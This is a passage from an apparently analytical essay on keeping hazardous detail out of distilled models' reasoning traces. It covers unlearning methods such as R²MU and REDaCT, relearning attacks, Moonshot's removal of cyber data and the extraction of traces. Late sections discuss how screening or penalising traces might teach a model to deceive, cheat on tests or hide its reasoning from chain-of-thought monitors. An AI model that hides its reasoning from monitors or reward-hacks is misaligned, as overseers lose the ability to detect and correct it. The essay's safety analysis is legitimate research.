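| 14B | R²MU without step 4 | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
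| 14B | R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

R²MU nearly eliminated the leaks and kept most of the students' reasoning ability, though both students lost some general knowledge. Step 4 is essential, since the smaller student solved nothing without it.

The leak rates look less impressive once you read the traces behind them. In the two printed examples, the student's trace after R²MU is a long run of fragments such as "wait, no, no, what is it?" The grader gives gibberish a 1, the same grade it gives a coherent statement that the student doesn't know. A student that produces gibberish about virology isn't disclosing anything dangerous, but it also can't help someone with a harmless question about viruses.

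### Reasoning collapse and REDaCT

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) measured how often models undergo what it calls reasoning collapse, in which the model writes incoherent or endlessly repeated text and often never reaches an answer. After R²MU, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student collapsed on at least 95% of the *R-TOFU* questions about authors it was supposed to forget.

That student was the version released with *R-TOFU*, and Li, Chen and Ding found that it scored zero on grade-school mathematics even before unlearning. They trained another copy that solved 62% of those problems before R²MU and 49% to 57% after. But the first student's poor condition can't be the whole explanation, because Maccoby and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter student themselves, and R²MU made it collapse in 91% of the responses that didn't leak. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large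 Language Models* (2025) also reports meaningless repetitions of "wait" after R²MU in models that take images.

REDaCT intervenes while the student responds, without changing the student's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace, along with the question and up to two preceding sentences. When the classifier finds a leak, REDaCT cuts the trace just before that sentence and inserts a short sequence of learned vectors, which act like invented words. The student then continues. REDaCT repeats this up to three times if necessary, and also checks the answer.

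Suppose the student writes "Let me think about this loaf. It takes 340 grams of rye flour." The program would keep the first sentence and insert the vectors, and the student would then write that it doesn't know the recipe.

Maccoby and Wang trained the vectors with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{idk}} + \max(0,\, m_f - L_{\text{forget}}) + \max(0,\, L_{\text{retain}} - m_r)$$

Each *L* on the right is the student's loss on one possible continuation. The first term makes an "I don't know" response likely. The second makes the leaking text unlikely, but has no effect once the loss on that text exceeds $m_f$. The third helps prevent collapse by keeping ordinary reasoning from becoming too unlikely, and has no effect once the loss on that reasoning is below $m_r$.

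On the 8-billion-parameter student, REDaCT removed the targeted facts from every answer and scored between 0.977 and 1 for removing them from reasoning traces, where 1 means the fact is completely absent. Every response was a coherent refusal. A combined measure of the student's performance on other questions was 0.787 before removal and stayed between 0.771 and 0.786 afterward. With R²MU, it was at most 0.585. Responses to questions about the authors it was trained to forget took 5.9% longer.

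Most of those questions had also supplied training data for the vectors, so the fairer test used new questions that combined several facts. No answers leaked this time either, but on the smallest forget set the trace score dropped to 0.921 and 7% of responses collapsed.

REDaCT also depends on knowing what to look for. The researchers labelled its training data from a list of facts about each invented author, which is feasible for a few hundred biographies but much harder for a whole area of biology. They didn't test it on hazardous knowledge. The more basic limit is that REDaCT removes nothing from the model's weights. A company that serves a model through its own website could use REDaCT as a filter, but anyone who downloads an open-weight student can run it without the filter. *STaR* (Zhou, Cong and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed checking and blocking sensitive content in the trace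 as a model responds, and it has the same limit.

### Training a different response into the weights

The rewriting method from *GUARD* changes the weights. Yan and colleagues used it to raise the 8-billion-parameter student's average rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 45% to 96%. The method scored 0.89 out of 1 for keeping responses coherent and free of invented facts, compared with 0.35 for R²MU. However, it scored only about 0.6 for removing facts about fictional authors from traces, while R²MU scored around 0.9.

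Part of that gap may come from how *R-TOFU* scores traces. Its original measure gives higher scores to text that looks unlike the original trace, so a string of punctuation scores very well. Maccoby and Wang found that the similarity part of the measure ranked R²MU's collapsed output above REDaCT's coherent refusals on 96% of prompts. A useful test has to count leaks, refusals, invented facts and gibberish separately.

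Li, Chen and Ding trained the student to give false answers to private questions instead of refusing. They had it write a false answer and a plausible trace leading to it, then trained it to prefer these to its real ones. Accuracy on the private questions fell from 80% to 32% without reducing accuracy on the others, but the trace leak score was still 0.44. The method seems poorly suited to hazardous detail, since a procedure with one false quantity may still be mostly correct.

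### Does the removal last?

An open-weight student will probably be trained further, at least by users adapting it to their own work. Wang, Fan and colleagues state that they didn't test whether further training brings the removed knowledge back. Yan and colleagues didn't test this either, though they did try rewordings, jailbreaks and three-turn questioning, which lowered their trace score only slightly. The evidence on further training comes from ordinary language models, and most of it is discouraging.

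The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples can restore most of its hazardous capabilities. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that unrelated fine-tuning weakened unlearning, and that training on the forgotten topic weakened it more. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), ordinary training to follow instructions raised a model's score on forgotten news stories from 40.2 to 58.1. The new training data was unlikely to contain those stories, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge.

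When the new training does cover the forgotten topic, it is harder to tell whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by splitting the forgotten facts in two, retraining the model on one half and testing it on the other. If the facts are unrelated to each other, any improvement on the second half must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

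Some unlearning resists later fine-tuning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) ran 50 rounds of unlearning on WMDP material and followed each with the same fine-tuning attack. The attack reversed only the unlearning done after the model's general performance began to fall, and a 0.1% disruption could be enough to lose this resistance. R²MU lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's MMLU score by 6.6 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but on this evidence I would expect R²MU to be easy to reverse.

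### Going back to the base model

A developer who still has the base model and the training records can avoid most of these problems by discarding the student, screening the traces and fine-tuning again. The new student is never trained on the passages that the screen removed, so it retains nothing from them that could be recovered later. It will still learn from any hazardous passages that the screen missed.

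Training a student may take less computing than it sounds. Two passes over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student take about 1.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 1,150 chip-hours at 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for one modern data-centre chip.

Retraining can't remove anything that was already in the base model. If the base model also produces the detail when tested, the developer needs a different base, ideally one whose makers filtered its pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

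## What do developers do about hazardous reasoning in practice?

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have described how they filter reasoning data for correctness and readability, but neither lists a filter for hazardous detail. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the later training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Developers of closed models mostly withhold full traces from users. This makes it harder for outsiders to train on the traces, but it doesn't address hazardous detail in the traces that the companies use to train their own student models.

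### What the makers of open models check

In its 2025 report on Qwen3, the Qwen team listed the faults it filtered out of the records that began the model's reasoning training: wrong final answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, traces that disagree with their answers, mixed languages, and questions too similar to its test questions. Several of these faults show up only in the trace, so the team must have checked the traces in some way. DeepSeek's readability filter also covered traces. Both companies could have run a guard model over the traces, but neither reports doing so.

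In 2025, OpenThoughts, an open project that builds reasoning datasets, tried many ways of verifying and filtering a teacher model's answers, but none made the student models significantly better. A project that gets this result has little reason to filter answers, and even less reason to filter reasoning traces, except for safety.

Developers may filter hazardous reasoning without reporting it. The Qwen team, for example, has had a suitable tool since 2025, its own Qwen3Guard. A company might leave a safety filter out of a technical report because the report is about mathematics scores, or because describing the filter would help people get around it. It might also have checked a sample of the data, found nothing dangerous, and decided not to filter.

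Outsiders can check training data for hazardous reasoning when it is public. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, NVIDIA's Nemotron models are among the few with open post-training datasets. Anyone with enough computing power could run a guard model on those datasets and read a sample of the records it flags.

The same article describes the latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models, from the research institute Ai2, as distilled from a mix of open and closed models. A developer with several teachers would need to know how each handles dangerous requests in its traces, which the teachers' makers may never have published. Screening the finished dataset is probably easier.

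### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, details the cyber work. Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security tasks in its reinforcement learning and to security content in its mid-training data, the general text used between pretraining and the final stages. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

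Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Moonshot gave the model the source code, a short hint, the compiled program, and three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. The scores below come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
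|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version trained without the removal had gained 57.2 points on Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Maier calls the effect measurable but limited, which seems right.

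At least two things probably limited the effect. Moonshot made its cuts after pretraining, so the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Exploiting a flaw also depends on reading and writing code well, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. A filter could work better against a particular chemical procedure, which a model can't learn by practising ordinary programming. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering biology out of pretraining had a much larger effect.

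Moonshot also had a fairly modest stated aim, which was to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks. It ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the released version scores below DeepSeek's open model on this test, but the version trained without the removal would have scored above it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

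Removing hazardous knowledge matters more if a model doesn't refuse harmful requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The model helped with work on exploits without pushback, and its safeguards did not block that work. If K3.1 Pro behaves the same way, its users are limited mainly by what the model can do.

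Maier describes the removal by subject and training stage but does not mention reasoning traces. Removing every record about security would also remove the traces in those records, but it would miss a hazardous detail that the teacher worked out while answering an ordinary coding question. A prompt screen similarly misses the ginger loaf recipe in a trace about why loaves keep well. It is not reported whether Moonshot also searched the traces it kept.

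### Why closed developers withhold traces

Companies that sell access to reasoning models usually obscure the full trace, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. Users often get a summary instead. The brief defines adversarial distillation as training a model on another model's output covertly or without permission. The main safety concern it raises is that the student model gains the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. It singles out coding, which is useful in cyberattacks, and scientific reasoning, which could be relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

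Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives much the same reason. Companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities, and Anthropic expects this to increase the risk of serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI also presented distillation as a safety issue. It separately argued for protecting exact traces in cybersecurity, where its student models had learned more from them than from summaries.

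These arguments are about abilities and missing safeguards, so they would apply even if no trace contained dangerous facts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) comes closer to the problem of a hazardous trace behind a refusal. It warns that extracted reasoning can help others copy the model's abilities and "can reveal information withheld from the final answer". That information could be a dangerous procedure or something harmless, such as a failed attempt at a proof.

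The companies also have money at stake. Toner (2026), in testimony for the US Senate, explained that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the distillation they detected as a breach of contract because it was meant to train directly competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. It also argues that distillation undermines export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supports. A company would have good commercial reasons to withhold its traces even if they were safe, so withholding them is weak evidence that they are dangerous.

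Outsiders have nevertheless extracted protected traces from commercial models. Defences have since improved. O'Shei reports that the success rate of such attempts in OpenAI's internal test fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

Traces taken without permission may still contain hazardous detail, because the teacher's company never meant anyone to read them and may not have removed anything. The student's developer can hardly ask the company what they contain. OpenAI attributed a core part of the distillation campaign it disrupted to people working on behalf of Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this. If the attribution is correct, it matters more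 whether Moonshot's removal of cyber material covered traces.

A company that withholds reasoning traces from customers can still train its own models on them. Anthropic points out that frontier companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the Frontier Model Forum treats this as a legitimate use. Neither describes how a company should screen the traces for hazardous detail before distillation, although the company has the complete text and knows how it trained the teacher model.

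### The case for showing traces

O'Shei objects that users pay for the tokens in a trace and need them to supervise long automated tasks. A trace isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it often contains the first sign that something has gone wrong. If an agent has stopped following instructions, a person reading the trace may notice sooner and be able to stop it before it deletes something.

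Visible reasoning also helps outside research. Zhou and colleagues could find refusals with hazardous traces only because DeepSeek-R1's traces are readable. Yamaguchi and colleagues made models continue from traces cut off partway, which requires control over the traces as well as the ability to read them. If companies hid the reasoning of every strong model, outside researchers would have to rely on those companies to report how often refusals come with hazardous traces.

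A closed developer could reply that it can read the traces itself, run a monitor over them, and warn a customer when an agent goes off course. It could also show full traces to vetted researchers under an agreement, which would answer much of the research case for disclosure. Monitoring is less satisfying for customers, who have to rely on the developer's monitor to detect problems in tasks that they understand better than the developer does. A summary of the trace helps them only if the system that writes it picks out the important sentence.

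How much a company needs to withhold depends on which danger it is worried about. If it is worried about hazardous detail, it could hide only the traces that a guard flags and show the rest in full. The guard would make mistakes, but a customer debugging a payroll program would usually see everything. If the company is worried that student models learn skills from exact traces, hiding only flagged traces is not enough, because ordinary mathematics and coding traces are the ones a distiller most wants. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence for this second worry, since most of its hacking ability remained after security data was removed. But the second worry also fits the companies' commercial interests, and it justifies hiding nearly all traces from everyone.

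### Leaving traces alone so that monitors can use them

Some developers deliberately avoid training a model to write acceptable traces. Suppose a monitor, a program or person that reads traces for signs of misbehaviour, flags a baking assistant for writing, "This is the secret loaf, but if I call it a spiced cake nobody will notice." If training penalises sentences like that one, the assistant might learn to stop passing off the loaf as a cake, or it might learn to keep doing it without writing the sentence.

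OpenAI took this view when it released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. It said it had not directly supervised their reasoning traces, so that the traces would stay useful for detecting misbehaviour. It also advised developers not to show the traces directly to users, because they might contain harmful content or information that the model had been told to leave out of its answer. Such material is more likely to appear in the traces when training gives the model no incentive to keep it out.

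A trace without its own reward is still shaped by training. Let *R* be the reward for the final answer, measured relative to the average. A standard form of reinforcement learning moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *z* the trace and *y* the answer, as before. The reward depends only on the answer, but the first term makes the trace before a well-rewarded answer more probable as well. If the model works out the ginger loaf recipe and then declines, a high reward for the refusal strengthens the reasoning that contains the recipe, just as it would strengthen a clean trace.

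The conflict may be smaller in practice. In *Chain of Risk*, GPT-OSS-20B rarely wrote a severe trace before a safe answer, so a developer may be able to leave traces unrewarded and still get few hazardous traces. But this is only one model, and its training on safety policies or OpenAI's removal of some hazardous material from the pretraining data could explain the result.

Asking a teacher model to keep its traces clean may not be enough. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) treats this poor control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its trace will have more trouble deceiving a monitor. But the same weakness is a problem for developers generating training data. An instruction to leave out dangerous detail did seem to help with DeepSeek-R1 in the Tsinghua and Huawei study, but the resulting traces would still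 need screening. Newer teachers may follow such instructions better, which would make the dataset safer but monitoring less reliable.

### Can a developer screen the data without weakening a monitor?

Screening a student's training data doesn't change the teacher. The developer removes dangerous traces from the copy used for training and doesn't have to penalise the teacher for writing them, so the teacher can go on writing revealing traces for its own monitor. This is the main reason developers can both monitor the teacher and keep hazardous detail out of the student's training data.

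The effect on the student model depends on what the developer does with a flagged record. Dropping the record removes one training example and doesn't reward the student for hiding anything. Ending the trace before the hazardous instructions and adding a plain decision to decline should also be fairly safe for monitoring, because the remaining reasoning still explains the refusal.

The risk is greater when the developer cuts a step from the trace but keeps an answer that depends on it. Suppose a user asks whether a ginger loaf will fit the oven schedule, and the teacher reconstructs the secret baking time to answer. If the developer deletes only the baking time, the student sees a correct answer without the information it was based on. After training on enough records like this, the student might learn to use information without writing it down. To avoid this, the developer should also change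 the answer or drop the record.

A broad safety filter could also do more damage than a narrow one. A monitor looks for statements such as "I could pass this test by cheating", which contain no hazardous detail. If a broad filter removes every trace in which the teacher says something like this, the student may see few examples of bad intentions stated openly. It might then be less likely to misbehave, or only less likely to say so. But keeping these traces to help the monitor could make the misbehaviour itself more common. In Azarbal and colleagues' work on reward hacking, the traces that openly mentioned passing the tests may have been what taught the student to cheat.

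When the student writes its own training data, as in ThinkSafe, screening that data is closer to penalising the trace. One round selects only mildly. Over many rounds, the student would increasingly write whatever the guard accepts, including dangerous reasoning in words that the guard doesn't recognise. This would be easier to detect if the developer used one guard to select the data and a different monitor to watch the finished student.

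A developer could measure the effect of screening directly by training one student on screened records and another on unscreened ones, then giving both a set of tasks that tempt them to cheat. The developer would then compare the share of each student's actual cheating that a monitor catches from the traces. Counting alarms alone would be misleading, since a student that cheats less should set off fewer.
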